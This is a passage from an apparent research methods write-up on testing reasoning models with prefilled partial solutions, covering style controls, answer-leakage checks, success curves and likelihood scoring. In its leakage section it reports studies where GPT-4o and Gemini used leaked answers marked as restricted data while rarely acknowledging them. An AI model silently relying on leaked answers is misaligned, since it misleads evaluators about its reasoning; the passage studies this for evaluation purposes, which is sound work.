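| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The inserted text did the most damage when it came at the very start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning, the average success rate rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which improved but stayed below 60%. Restating the question seems to keep the model on the right problem, even though it adds no new information.

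A prefix at the start of the reasoning section replaces the paragraph in which the model would restate the problem. A simple remedy is to let the model write its restatement first and insert the partial solution after it. Li and Goyal didn't do this with correct guidance because the model's own text might contain an error that would mislead it. That risk is small if the model is cut off before it starts solving the problem, but no one has tested whether the restatement also helps a model use correct text it didn't write.

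How well a model tolerates inserted text also depends on its training. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on correct reasoning from one of three larger models. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's reasoning recovered from interruptions less often than the others, although their benchmark scores were similar. Ordinary RL then raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 percentage points but their benchmark scores by only 5 to 8. So a model that finishes more solutions from foreign prefixes after RL may have become better at handling foreign text, and its mathematics may have improved much less than the result suggests.

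### Controls for style

The most direct control for style is to have the tested model reword the partial solution. It receives the human text and is told to write the same steps as the opening of its own reasoning, without adding anything. Models often fill gaps without being asked, so a person or a judge model has to check the rewrite against the original step by step. If the rewrite explains why the geometric sequence works and the original doesn't, comparing results from the two versions no longer isolates the effect of style.

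The experimenter also needs a control prefix in the same style but without useful content, such as an opening that only restates the question. If the real prefix comes from DeepSeek-R1, the control should too, and it should be the same length. Any increase in success rate over the unaided batch shows how much the style contributes by itself.

A correct start to a different problem is easier to produce, since the experimenter can shuffle the existing prefixes. But the interruption test shows that such text can distract a model badly, so it isn't a neutral baseline. On problems the model almost never solves, the experimenter can't see this harm because the success rate is already near zero. The foreign style might double the model's thinking while the wrong problem cancels the benefit, and the experimenter would see 0% and conclude that style has no effect. The restatement is the better control,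 and the experimenter can use the shuffled prefixes to check whether the model follows whatever it receives.

It also helps to report how likely the tested model was to write the prefix itself. For a prefix of T tokens t₁ to t_T, the average log-probability per token is

(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | problem, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

An average of −0.3 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 74%, and −2.0 to about 14%. The raw number is hard to interpret alone, so the experimenter should compute the same figure for the model's own openings to the problem, placed in the same position.

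A low value doesn't prove that the style is foreign. The geometric sequence would be improbable in any wording because the model rarely produces the idea. The average can also barely reflect the one token that matters. A token with a log-probability of −12 lowers the average by 0.2 in a 60-token human prefix but by only 0.006 in a 2,000-token reasoning trace. Comparing two wordings of the same steps avoids most of these problems, and plotting the value token by token shows whether the low probability comes from the idea or from the phrasing. This control is impossible with providers that don't return token probabilities.

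Each problem should also have prefixes by several writers, for example two people and two models, that stop at the same step. If the model succeeds 40% of the time after one writer's prefix and 5% after another's, an average over problems with one writer each would mostly reflect who wrote the solutions.

Finding out whether models notice inserted text requires a separate test. The experimenter can prefill the same steps in the model's own wording and in another source's wording, then count how often the model abandons the approach in each case. Asking the model which text it wrote is easier but less informative, since a model could recognise text it didn't write when asked and still use it without difficulty.

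### A worked two-by-two example

Four kinds of prefix are enough to separate content from style. Suppose the tested model writes short solutions, and the foreign text comes from a reasoning model that doubts and checks itself. The useful prefixes contain the decisive step of each problem, and the useless ones only restate the question. All four have the same length. The experimenter samples 64 rollouts per prefix on 100 problems, where the fresh unaided success rate is 2%. These success rates are invented:

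| | Own style | Foreign style |
|---|---|---|
| Useless content | 2% | 8% |
| Useful content | 34% | 22% |

The usual experiment tests only the useful foreign prefix, so it would compare 22% with the unaided 2% and attribute all 20 points to the partial solution. Foreign text without useful content already gives 8%, so 6 of those points come from the style and 14 from the content. The same content adds 32 points when it is in the model's own words. The usual experiment would therefore overstate the effect of the content in this prefix and understate how well the model can use the idea.

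Averaging over the rows would hide this. The foreign style adds 6 points when the content is useless and subtracts 12 when it is useful. The average, −3, looks like a small effect. The interaction is the difference between the two content effects, 14 − 32 = −18 points, which means the foreign style makes the useful step much harder to use.

Success rates near zero have little room to fall, which can create an apparent interaction when effects are measured in percentage points. The conclusion here also holds when effects are measured in odds. Useful content multiplies the odds of success by about 25 in the model's own style and by about 3 in the foreign style.

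The interaction combines four measured rates. If their errors are independent and of similar size, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two rates, so estimating it with the same precision takes roughly twice as many problems. Resampling by problem still works, as long as each problem's four success rates are kept together.

The 6-point gain from useless foreign text is still unexplained. If longer thinking is the cause, continuations after that text should be longer than the unaided rollouts, and telling the model to check every step, with no prefix, should raise its success rate from 2% towards 8%.

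## Checking whether the partial solution gives the answer away

When useful content in the prefix raises the success rate, as in the two-by-two example, the model may have finished a real argument or copied the answer from the prefix. A verifier marks both as correct, so the experimenter has to check each prefix for answer leakage, meaning help that reveals the answer, or so much of it that the model no longer needs the skill under test.

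### Four kinds of leakage

The most obvious leak is a stated answer. Even very short prefixes can contain one, because many solutions to competition problems state the result before proving it. If a solution to the circle problem begins "We claim that the answer is n − k", the first line is enough for a perfect score.

Other prefixes leave only trivial arithmetic. After a prefix that ends with "the first n − k terms approach 1 and the remaining k approach 0", the model only has to add. Many AIME problems ask for a + b, where a/b is the fraction that solves the problem, so a model given the fraction has almost nothing left to do.

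An intermediate result can also remove the hard step while leaving some work to do. A model given the geometric sequence still has to take the limit, but it no longer has to think of the sequence. This counts as leakage if the experiment is meant to show that the model can solve the problem, but not if it only tests whether the model can take the limit.

Finally, the prefix may already contain everything the verifier scores. If a programming prefix ends after a complete, working function, the combined program passes the unit tests even if the model adds only a comment.

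Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, measured how much stated answers and trivial arithmetic help. They gave two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100 AIME problems and placed a hint after each one. Some hints attributed the correct answer to a professor, and others presented it as restricted data left in the prompt by mistake. A further set replaced the professor's answer with an arithmetic expression that evaluates to it. These are the numbers of correct responses out of 100:

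| Hint | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 50 |
| Expression with two operators, from a professor | 25 | 55 |
| Answer, from a professor | 46 | 67 |
| Answer, marked as restricted data | 68 | 49 |

GPT-4o gave 29 more correct responses when given the professor's answer, but only 8 more when given an expression that a calculator could evaluate. A model may therefore make only partial use of a leak that a person would spot at once.

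The table counts responses in the wrong format as failures, while the published accuracies appear to leave them out. Gemini's published accuracy rises from 68% to 92% with the restricted answer, but only 53 of those 100 responses had the right format, so the number of correct responses fell by one.

### Searching for the answer and its equivalents

The easiest check is to search the prefix for the stored answer. A plain text search misses equivalent forms, since a solution can write 1/2 as 0.5, 50%, 12/24 or "half". For formulas, the experimenter can substitute several random values for the symbols and look for any expression in the prefix that equals the answer every time. Small integers cause false alarms. An answer of 3 will turn up in most prefixes as an exponent or a case number, so a person has to read each match.

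A hint can still give the answer away after the answer itself is removed. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models the correct answers to questions they had got wrong and asked them to write hints for themselves. If a hint contained the answer, the model had to rewrite it, up to three times. If the answer was still there, the software masked it. But masking the last number in "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10" leaves "12 − 2", which is enough to work out the answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan acknowledge that subtler leaks may have survived and that their filter may have rejected harmless hints.

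A hint can pass a careful search for the answer and still supply most of the solution. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) took 197 problems that a version of Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each. The same model, with access to a reference solution, diagnosed the failed attempts and wrote advice on how to repair them. A filter discarded advice if a search found the exact answer in it or a judge model rejected it. With the remaining advice, the model solved the problems in 68.6% of attempts. The model had been instructed to write four to eight ordered steps when an attempt needed substantial repair, so the advice may have removed much of the difficulty without stating the answer.

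### Forcing an immediate answer

A more direct check is to make the model answer from the prefix without further reasoning. With an open reasoning model, the experimenter closes the reasoning section right after the prefix, starts the visible reply with "The final answer is" and allows about 20 tokens. If the model often answers correctly, the prefix has probably given the answer away.

The experimenter also needs the same measurement without a prefix, because some answers are easy to guess. If the model guesses correctly 10% of the time from the problem alone, a rate of 12% with the prefix does not indicate a leak. A prefix that only restates the problem, in the style of the partial solution, is a useful second baseline.

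Forcing an answer can also miss leaks. A reasoning model has rarely had to answer partway through its reasoning, and it may produce nonsense even when the prefix states the answer. To measure this, the experimenter can add the correct answer to the end of each prefix and force an answer again. If the model then succeeds only 70% of the time, the test misses many stated answers. Letting the model work for 50 or 100 tokens before it answers catches more of the answers that follow from the prefix by trivial arithmetic, but at some point the model is solving the problem itself.

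This check doesn't suit programming tasks, where the program itself is the answer. The experimenter can instead run the unit tests on the prefix alone.

### How a 60% completion rate shrinks

Suppose that a model almost never solves any of 100 problems unaided but reaches the right answer in 60% of rollouts after a prefix. When forced to answer immediately from the same prefix, it is right 35% of the time. Subtraction suggests that the model's own reasoning contributes 25 points. In this invented example, the averages combine three groups of problems:

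| Problems | Correct when forced to answer | Correct with further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with the answer nearly stated | 90% | 90% |
| 40 with real work left | 5% | 75% |
| 30 with an easily guessed answer | 20% | 10% |
| All 100 | 35% | 60% |

On the 40 problems where the model works out the answer, reasoning adds 70 points, which raises the score across all 100 problems by 28 points. On the problems with easily guessed answers, reasoning makes the model miss some answers it would have guessed correctly. This lowers the overall score by 3 points, so the net gain is 25 points.

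Subtracting the correct immediate answers gives only an approximate measure of reasoning, and the error can go either way. This method treats every correct immediate answer as one the model could not have reached by reasoning, so it gives too little credit to a model that could have derived the answer even though its prefix contained it. If the model needs a few lines to extract a leaked answer, the method gives it too much credit, because those successes look like reasoning.

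Comparing the two rates problem by problem is better. Setting aside every problem with a forced-answer rate above 50% leaves 70 problems here, and the model completes 47% of them. The other 30 provide no evidence about the skill at this cut, so they don't count as failures. For those problems, the experimenter can move the cut back to before the leak and sample again.

### The same prefix for a weaker model

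Running a much weaker model on the same prefixes can detect an intermediate result that removes the hard step. A forced answer can't, because the model still needs several lines of routine work to finish. Suppose the tested model completes 47% of the remaining 70 problems and a model a tenth of its size completes 40%, although neither solves any of them unaided. Then the prefixes have removed nearly everything that made the problems hard. If the smaller model completes only 3%, the rest of the solution still requires something that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks.

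If the small model can't follow the prefix, its failure isn't evidence of how hard the remaining work is. A simple test is to give it the whole solution except a routine last step. If it still can't finish, the length or style of the text may be the obstacle, and the experimenter should choose a slightly stronger model.

### The prefix without the problem

If a model can answer from the prefix without seeing the problem, the prefix probably contains the answer or something close to it. Reasoning models often restate the problem at the start, so the experimenter has to remove any restatement before running this check. Otherwise the model can solve the problem from the restatement.

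Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, ran a version of this test on hints for multiple-choice questions about photographs. They trained a small model to write a hint before a larger model answered. GPT-5 had written the training hints with access to the correct answers, so the small model might have learned to give answers away. GPT-5 also acted as an editor and revised 8.4% of the first proposals. The researchers discarded the 2.6% of hints that still broke the rules at the end.

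They then read 100 randomly chosen test hints by hand and found none that revealed the answer. With no leaks in 100, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to pick the correct option without the photograph. Some probes received only the answer options, while others also received the hint. Adding the hint never raised accuracy significantly above that of the options alone or above the 25% expected by chance.

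The options-only probes are an important control, because test writers sometimes make the correct option longer or more specific than the others. The main weakness is that the probe used MiniLM, a small language encoder, which may miss inferences that a large model would make easily. If the options are a horse, a zebra, a cow and a goat, "check whether the animal has stripes" nearly gives the answer away, but a small probe might not connect stripes with zebras. Giving the options and the hint to the tested model, again without the photograph, would be a stricter test.

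### Changing the problem's numbers

The experimenter can also change the problem so that a copied answer is wrong. In the circle problem with k = 3, the answer is 9 when n = 12 and 11 when n = 14, and the geometric sequence works for both. A model that answers 11 after n changes from 12 to 14 has worked out the limit for the new problem, while one that answers 9 has probably copied the old answer.

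The model may copy the answer from its training data instead of the prefix. Competition solutions are widely available online, and the first lines of a famous one may be enough for the model to recall the rest. Searching the prefix for the answer would not detect this leak, but changing the numbers in the problem often does.

Each changed problem needs a new reference answer, and someone has to confirm that the method still works. Intermediate results in the prefix need updating too. If the prefix still contains "the first nine terms approach 1", a model that answers 9 may have reasoned correctly from a false statement.

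The experimenter should count how often the model gives the old answer, because a fall in accuracy is a poor measure of copying. On problems that the model never solves unaided, accuracy is already zero and can't fall. On easier problems, a model may use a correct hint but resist a wrong one. Marioriyad and colleagues saw this with GPT-4o on logic problems where the task is to find which of several statements together imply a conclusion. Showing GPT-4o the correct answer, marked as restricted data, raised its accuracy from 34% to 69%. When a wrong answer was presented in the same way, accuracy was 38%. GPT-4o may have been able to recognise a correct answer that it could not find by itself.

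Other wrong hints greatly reduced accuracy. On school mathematics problems with awkward numbers, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68% to 30% when the hint was a four-operator expression that evaluated to a wrong answer.

### Why models rarely mention the leak

The last check is to read the continuations by hand, starting with the successes from the shortest prefixes. A model that has copied the answer from the prefix may state it before deriving it, skip the step that should produce it, or find a contradiction and give the right answer anyway. These signs are easy to miss in a long rollout, so it helps to have two people read the same sample independently.

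Searching for phrases such as "the hint says" is not enough to replace this reading, because a model can use a hint without acknowledging it. In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, the restricted answer quadrupled the number of AIME problems that GPT-4o solved, but only about 3% of its responses acknowledged the hint. On the logic problems, the restricted answer roughly doubled the accuracy of both models, and they acknowledged it in 1% to 3% of responses. These rates come from a judge model that saw both the hint and the reasoning, so a phrase search would probably have found even fewer acknowledgments.

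How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the hint's form. On AIME, Gemini acknowledged 78% of the two-operator expressions but none of the answers that came directly from the professor. A phrase search would therefore have missed the hints that helped Gemini most, while catching most of those that helped it a little.

Wu and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts while the model was writing. At each step, they allowed only tokens that the same model would give a probability above 2% without the advice. The advice could still influence which of those tokens it chose, but the model could no longer write things that would make no sense to someone who hadn't seen the advice. Matches to a list of telltale phrases fell from 25.44 to 0.02 per rollout, and the success rate fell from 68.6% to 5.7%.

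Leakage may explain only part of the 63-point difference, because the restriction also blocks legitimate steps to which the model assigns low probability. The missing idea in a hard problem is often such a step. For example, if the model gives the first token of the geometric sequence a 1% chance, the restriction prevents it from writing the sequence even when the advice points directly to it.

The rollouts from their full method, which repeats the diagnosis and repair several times, are further evidence against relying on telltale phrases. They averaged only 0.015 such phrases each, but their measured overlap with the reference solution, excluding content already in the question, was still 71%. Other methods, which produced 26 to 39 telltale phrases per rollout, had overlaps of 78% to 80%. Any two correct solutions will share some content, so the overlap doesn't prove copying, but the near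 absence of telltale phrases doesn't show that the model worked independently either.

### When the verifier scores the prefix

A prefix can earn credit from the verifier even if the model contributes nothing. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (Xiao, 2026) found this in a computer-aided design experiment where a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed programs that build solid shapes. Xiao had trained the model on programs with a header, a line naming features such as "circle" or "thin". In the test, the model received the first 40% of each of 400 programs with the correct header, another program's header or no header. The baseline was a second model trained without headers.

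The score is the average share of the intended features that the finished solid has, and programs that fail to run score zero. With headers written as ordinary comments, the results were:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct header | 0.523 |
| Another program's header | 0.325 |
| No header | 0.243 |
| No header, model trained without headers | 0.406 |

Both headers were equally well formed, so the swap shows that the model used the header's content. The measured effect of a wrong header also depends on the baseline. It appears to help by 0.08 compared with the same model without a header, and to hurt by 0.08 compared with the model that never had one. Removing an input that a model has learned to use can itself do harm, so "no help" is not always a neutral condition.

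The leak came from how the software chose the text to score. It kept each program only up to the first line that assigned a finished shape to a variable called `result`. Programs with several parts have several such lines, and the first can fall within the 40% given as the prefix. As a result, 22.1% of the scored outputs lay wholly inside the prefix, and the software had discarded everything the model wrote. The prefix also contained at least one scored feature in 17.8% of the programs, often a circle, because the command for drawing one tends to come early.

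Xiao's comparisons between headers are still largely valid despite the leak. Every condition used the same prefixes, so the leak mostly hid differences rather than creating them. When Xiao repaired the software and ran the experiment again, the wrong header still did worse than the baseline. The leak is a bigger problem for a success curve, which compares prefixes of different lengths. Longer prefixes contain more of what the verifier scores, so the curve would rise even if the model wrote nothing useful.

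Running the verifier on each prefix alone shows how much of the credit is due to the prefix rather than to the model's continuation. The prefix must first be cut back to its last complete statement so that it can run.

Leakage can also occur when the help and the score come from the same checklist. Xiao generated the headers by searching program text for certain patterns. With the correct header, a score based on the same patterns rose 0.226 above the baseline, but a score based on the finished solids rose only 0.117. Almost all of the difference came from programs that contained the right patterns but didn't run.

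### If every useful prefix leaks something

One could object that no useful prefix could pass these checks, because a prefix that revealed nothing about the solution couldn't help. There is similar evidence from teaching. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) had 18 open models write series of hints for science questions and scored the hints on five automatic measures. They found that more informative hints tended to leak more.

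The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the test useless. It means that a success rate should come with a statement of what the prefix left for the model to do and what the result therefore can't test. For the circle problem, the statement could look like this:

| The prefix ends with | What the model still has to do | What success doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of finding a lower bound | Find a sequence and take the limit | Setting the goal |
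| The sequence 1, x, x² and so on | Take the limit, including the terms that wrap round | Finding the sequence |
| The limit of every term | Add the limits | Finding the sequence or taking the limit |
| "The answer is n − k" | Copy the answer | Any of these skills |

None of the rows covers the proof that the total never falls below n − k, which the verifier doesn't check.

If the model succeeds in 70% of rollouts after the sequence, the experimenter can claim that it usually works out the limit once it has the sequence. To claim that it nearly has the skill to solve the problem, the experimenter also needs evidence that it can find the sequence. The experimenter can look for this by asking the model to list 20 sequences worth trying, without solving the problem, and counting how often a geometric one with a very small ratio appears. These lists are much shorter than full solutions, so sampling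 thousands of them takes about as much compute as a few hundred rollouts. The request is a small hint, though, because it implies that trying particular sequences is a good idea.

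## How success after a prefix relates to success without one

A model that takes the limit in 70% of rollouts when given the geometric sequence may find that sequence by itself once in a hundred rollouts, or once in a billion. Elementary probability shows how the 70% relates to the unaided success rate.

For a given model, problem and reference solution, V(h) is the probability that a rollout starting from the first h tokens of the solution ends in a correct answer. V(0) is the unaided success rate, and a success curve estimates V(h) at several values of h. Researchers call V(h) the value of a partial response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) defines this value as the model's average reward given the text so far, which equals the success probability if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0.

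### A lower bound on the unaided rate

Without help, the model can succeed after writing exactly the reference prefix or after writing any other opening:

V(0) = P(prefix) × V(h) + P(another opening, then success)

The last term can't be negative, so

V(0) ≥ P(prefix) × V(h).

P(prefix) is the probability that the model, given only the problem, writes those h tokens in that order. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it can be computed for an open model without sampling, but V(h) has to be estimated from rollouts. The lower bound on V(0) holds only if the prefix is a prefill, placed where the model would write its own tokens. Success after a quoted solution or a hint gives no such bound, because the model doesn't get that input when it works unaided.

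The bound is correct but usually far too weak to use. Suppose the prefix has 200 tokens, and each has a probability of 1/e (about 37%) given the tokens before it. Then P(prefix) is e^−200, or about 10^−87. Even if the model always finished the solution from there, the bound would only guarantee an unaided success rate of about 10^−87.

P(prefix) is so small because it refers to one exact string, while the model could express the same idea in a vast number of ways. Let G be the set of all openings that contain the idea, in any wording. The same argument gives

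V(0) ≥ P(G) × V(G),

where V(G) is the average success rate after those openings, weighted by how often the model writes each one. If the idea turns up once in a hundred attempts and the model then succeeds 70% of the time, V(0) is at least 0.7%. The success rate after the reference prefix can't simply stand in for V(G), because the model's own version of the idea may be vaguer or come with mistakes.

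Rearranging the bound limits how often the model has the idea: P(G) ≤ V(0)/V(G). After 512 straight failures, the upper bound on V(0) is about 0.6%. If the model finishes 60% of the time once the idea is stated in its own words, it can have the idea in at most about 1% of its rollouts.

### Estimating the probability of an idea

To estimate P(G), the experimenter must first define the idea precisely enough for a judge to recognise it. For the circle problem, this means deciding whether an opening counts if it mentions a geometric sequence and then drops it. The experimenter then samples many unaided openings, each long enough for the idea to appear, and counts those that contain it. If 10 of 1,000 openings do, the 95% interval for P(G) is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The experimenter can then estimate V(G) by continuing the rollouts from those 10 openings.

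The judge's mistakes matter more as the idea gets rarer. If the idea appears once in 10,000 openings and the judge wrongly accepts one opening in 100, a sample of 100,000 contains about 10 real hits and 1,000 false ones, so someone has to check the accepted openings by hand.

Direct sampling requires too many samples when an idea appears only once in a million openings. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, recommend using methods from the literature on rare events. One method they discuss, subset simulation, comes from reliability engineering and splits a rare event into more likely stages. In the circle problem, the model might first consider making the numbers very unequal and then choose a geometric sequence. The experimenter estimates the probability of the first stage, samples again from openings that reached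 it to estimate the probability of the second, and multiplies the two.

Another method, importance sampling, draws from a distribution in which the event is common and corrects for the difference. The experimenter could sample openings after a hint and weight each by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. For 200-token openings, these weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a single opening may determine the estimate.

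### Why the curve rises on correct solutions

The success probability of any opening is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write that token. So if the experimenter cuts the model's own rollouts at any length, without selecting the good ones, the average V across the resulting prefixes equals V(0), the success probability with no prefix. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call V a martingale in *BRIAR* because of this property. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes a martingale as a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next step equal their current holdings.

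V can still change a lot within a single rollout. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) followed one GPT-4o solution to a mathematics problem, sampling 529 completions after each token. The success probability started at 0.31. When the model wrote "negative", which it had given a 31% chance, the success probability rose by at least 0.2. Averaged over all the words the model could have written there, the success probability can't change, so the other words must lower it by at least 0.09 on average.

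Reference solutions are not a fair sample of openings, because the experimenter chose them for being correct. The probability that a rollout starts with the prefix and also succeeds can be written in two ways:

P(prefix) × V(h) = V(0) × P(prefix | success)

Dividing both sides by P(prefix) × V(0) gives the selection identity:

V(h)/V(0) = P(prefix | success)/P(prefix)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts are correct, including 40 of the 200 that share a particular opening. The opening raises the success rate from 1% to 20%, a factor of 20. It appears in 40% of the correct rollouts and 2% of all rollouts, which is also a factor of 20.

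Openings with a high V are therefore overrepresented among successful rollouts. At any prefix length, the average of V over successful rollouts equals the average of V² over all rollouts, divided by V(0). The average of V² can't fall as the prefix gets longer, because the values of V spread out while their mean stays fixed. So for any model, the average of V over successful rollouts never falls as the prefix gets longer, and it ends at 1, although V can dip during a single successful rollout.

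A longer correct prefix can raise the success rate even when the generator has no skill, as an example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows. A "model" writes H letters, choosing a, b or c at random each time, and the result is correct if it contains no c. After h letters without a c, the success probability is (2/3)^(H−h). For 20 letters, it rises from 0.03% at the start to 1.7% after 10 letters, 13% after 15 and 44% after 18, because each correct letter in the prefix removes one chance to fail.

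Setlur and colleagues took most of their reference solutions from the tested model's own successful rollouts, so an overall rise in accuracy was to be expected. The position of the jump is more informative, since the source of the solutions gave no reason to expect it.

The identity also limits how much of a prefix's improbability can be related to success. Since V(h) can't exceed 1, a prefix can be at most 1/V(0) times as common among successful rollouts as among all rollouts. For a problem the model solves once in 25,000 attempts, this limit is 25,000, or about 10 nats. If the prefix has a negative log-probability of 200 nats, at least 190 of them reflect choices, mostly of wording, that successful rollouts don't share either. Setlur and colleagues use a related result in their theory of training, in which the distance between the base model and its successful rollouts grows only with the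 logarithm of the number of attempts.

When prefixes come from a solution written by a person or a stronger model, the success rate may not rise steadily as the prefix gets longer, because the tested model may continue that text badly. It must still end near 1 once the prefix contains the answer, so a rise somewhere is expected and doesn't by itself show that the model nearly has the skill.

### Two solvers with similar unaided rates

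Suppose a problem takes four steps in a fixed order. A "stuck" solver gets them right with probabilities of 0.9, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9. A "shaky" solver gets each one right with probability 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps that remain gives these success rates:

| Correct steps supplied | Stuck solver | Shaky solver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0065 | 0.0081 |
| One | 0.0072 | 0.027 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.09 |
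| Three | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In 512 unaided rollouts, the stuck solver would succeed about three times and the shaky solver about four times, so their results look the same. With a two-step prefix, the stuck solver would succeed in about 46 of 64 rollouts and the shaky solver in about 6, a difference much larger than the sampling error.

Dividing each success rate by the one below it gives the probability of the step between them. For the stuck solver, the second step has probability 0.0072/0.72 = 0.01. For the shaky solver, every ratio is 0.3, even though the differences between its success rates grow towards the end, which could suggest that only the last steps are hard.

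The two solvers also need different training. Raising the stuck solver's second step to 0.5 would lift its unaided success rate to 32%. Raising one of the shaky solver's steps to 0.9 would lift its rate only to 2.4%. It would need about 0.75 on all four steps to reach 32%.

The success rates after two and three steps don't depend on how rare the second step is. If its probability were one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, the stuck solver would still succeed 72% and 90% of the time from those prefixes. Only the rates before that step would change, and with a few hundred rollouts both would probably be measured as zero. V(h) can therefore be high whether RL could easily make the step more common or would never sample it.

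### When the steps don't form a simple chain

The calculation assumes that only one route leads to the answer, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never goes back to fix a mistake, but real solutions can violate all three assumptions.

Højmark and colleagues tested the single-route assumption on ten agent tasks, most of them run with GPT-4o. They estimated each milestone's success rate from 100 runs that started with the earlier milestones complete, multiplied the rates, and compared the product with the success rate in 100 full runs. When a full run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the product consistently underestimated success. They chose highly sequential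 tasks, which should have made the formula more accurate.

When a problem has several solution routes, the success rates after a prefix measure only how well the model does once it is on the reference route. A low V(h) doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem, and a correct step can even lower the success rate. Abdin and colleagues describe an equation that can be solved by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Their model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied, so a reference solution that took the other route would make the model look worse.

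Wrong steps can also lead to right answers, so the success rate can understate the value of correct steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a task in which a model reads a string of +1s and −1s and must choose which of them to multiply. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time. If the model chooses at random on a string of ten, its success rate is 50.05% at the start, 52% after five correct choices and 75% after nine. The rate barely rises over the first five choices because guessing already works half the time, even though a reliable solution needs every one of them.

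Steps are not independent when one hidden condition affects all of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the condition holds in a share r of runs, and every attempt succeeds if it holds and fails if it doesn't. Testing two steps separately gives a success rate of r for each, which predicts r² for both together, but the true rate is r. Suppose a model works carefully in 30% of its rollouts, gets all four steps right in those, and fails in the rest. Separate tests would give 0.3 for each step, the same as for the shaky solver, and would predict an unaided success rate of 0.81% when the true rate is 30%.

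Having the model continue from each prefix to the end avoids that error but can create another. If the model becomes careful or careless anew after each supplied prefix, the success rate is 30% at every cut. The ratios would then make the last step look like the only hard one, even though no single step is hard.

Success on a step may also depend on the exact text before it. A supplied second step may be cleaner than the model's own, and the model may do better after it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from states an agent reaches itself, and they stress that their test doesn't check this. The assumption is easier to defend for a puzzle like the Towers of Hanoi, where the next move depends only on the position of the disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate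 per step from a random subset of moves, assuming that all earlier moves were correct, and finds that the error rate changes very little as the number of disks grows.

Backtracking changes both the unaided success rates and how to interpret them. If both solvers notice every failed step and can retry it once, the shaky solver's unaided rate rises about eightfold, to 6.8%, and the stuck solver's rises about threefold, to 1.9%. With backtracking, the ratio between neighbouring success rates measures the chance of eventually getting past a step within the token limit, so a model could have a high ratio because it finds the idea readily or because it has room for many poor attempts.

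Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the strength of evidence from failed milestones depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Suppose an agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results give that confidence for deployments of up to 169 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is 10 attempts. A reasoning model that returns to its last sound step is closer to the second case, so repeated failures at separate steps are weaker evidence that it can't solve the whole problem.

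### Scoring the likelihood of the reference solution

The experimenter could also skip the rollouts and compute how likely the model is to write the whole reference solution. This takes one pass through the text and gives a graded result even when every rollout fails. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, uses likelihood to measure how much a hint or partial solution helps. For a model that answers without a separate reasoning section, the value of a prompt p for producing a text z is

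log₂ [P(z | p)/P(z)].

A value of 10 bits means that the prompt makes the text 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely.

Like P(prefix), this score applies to one exact string. Pass gives the example of a proof with a meaningless random string attached. A prompt containing only the random string scores high because it makes the combined text much more likely, even though it contributes nothing to the proof. Pass suggests instead scoring a standard form of the result, such as the verifier's verdict. If z is the verdict "correct" and p is a prefix, the ratio becomes V(h)/V(0), so the experimenter is again measuring success. Pass also proposes rewording the text while preserving its meaning, but leaves developing and testing that method to future work.

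For reasoning models, Pass takes the median over sampled trains of thought and adds a penalty for their length. The median is insensitive to the one train of thought in a billion that finds the decisive idea. That makes sense for measuring a typical use of a prompt, but a researcher studying latent ability may be looking for that rare train of thought.

Token probabilities could in principle separate the two solvers, since the stuck solver's second step has a surprisal of 4.6 nats and each of the shaky solver's steps has a surprisal of 1.2. In a real solution, however, these few nats are mixed with perhaps 200 nats from the choice of wording. The least likely tokens are also not always the important ones. In the GPT-4o solution, Abdin and colleagues marked the tokens with a probability of 10% or less separately from those that changed the success probability by at least 0.2, to show that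 the two sets differed. The word "negative", with a probability of 31%, was not an unusual word choice but had a large effect on success.

A model can also have a good average score but a low success rate, because scoring puts it back on the correct text after every token. Suppose a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 99%. Its average score would be excellent, but if any departure from that text made the solution fail, the model would succeed only about once in 23,000 rollouts.

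The two methods therefore give different results in several common cases:

| The tested model | Success after a prefix | Likelihood of the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Has the idea but words it differently | High, if it can use the supplied text | Low |
| Rarely finds the idea but finishes easily | High once the prefix contains the idea | Low at the idea, which is hard to tell from unusual wording |
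| Solves the problem by another route | Possibly low | Low |
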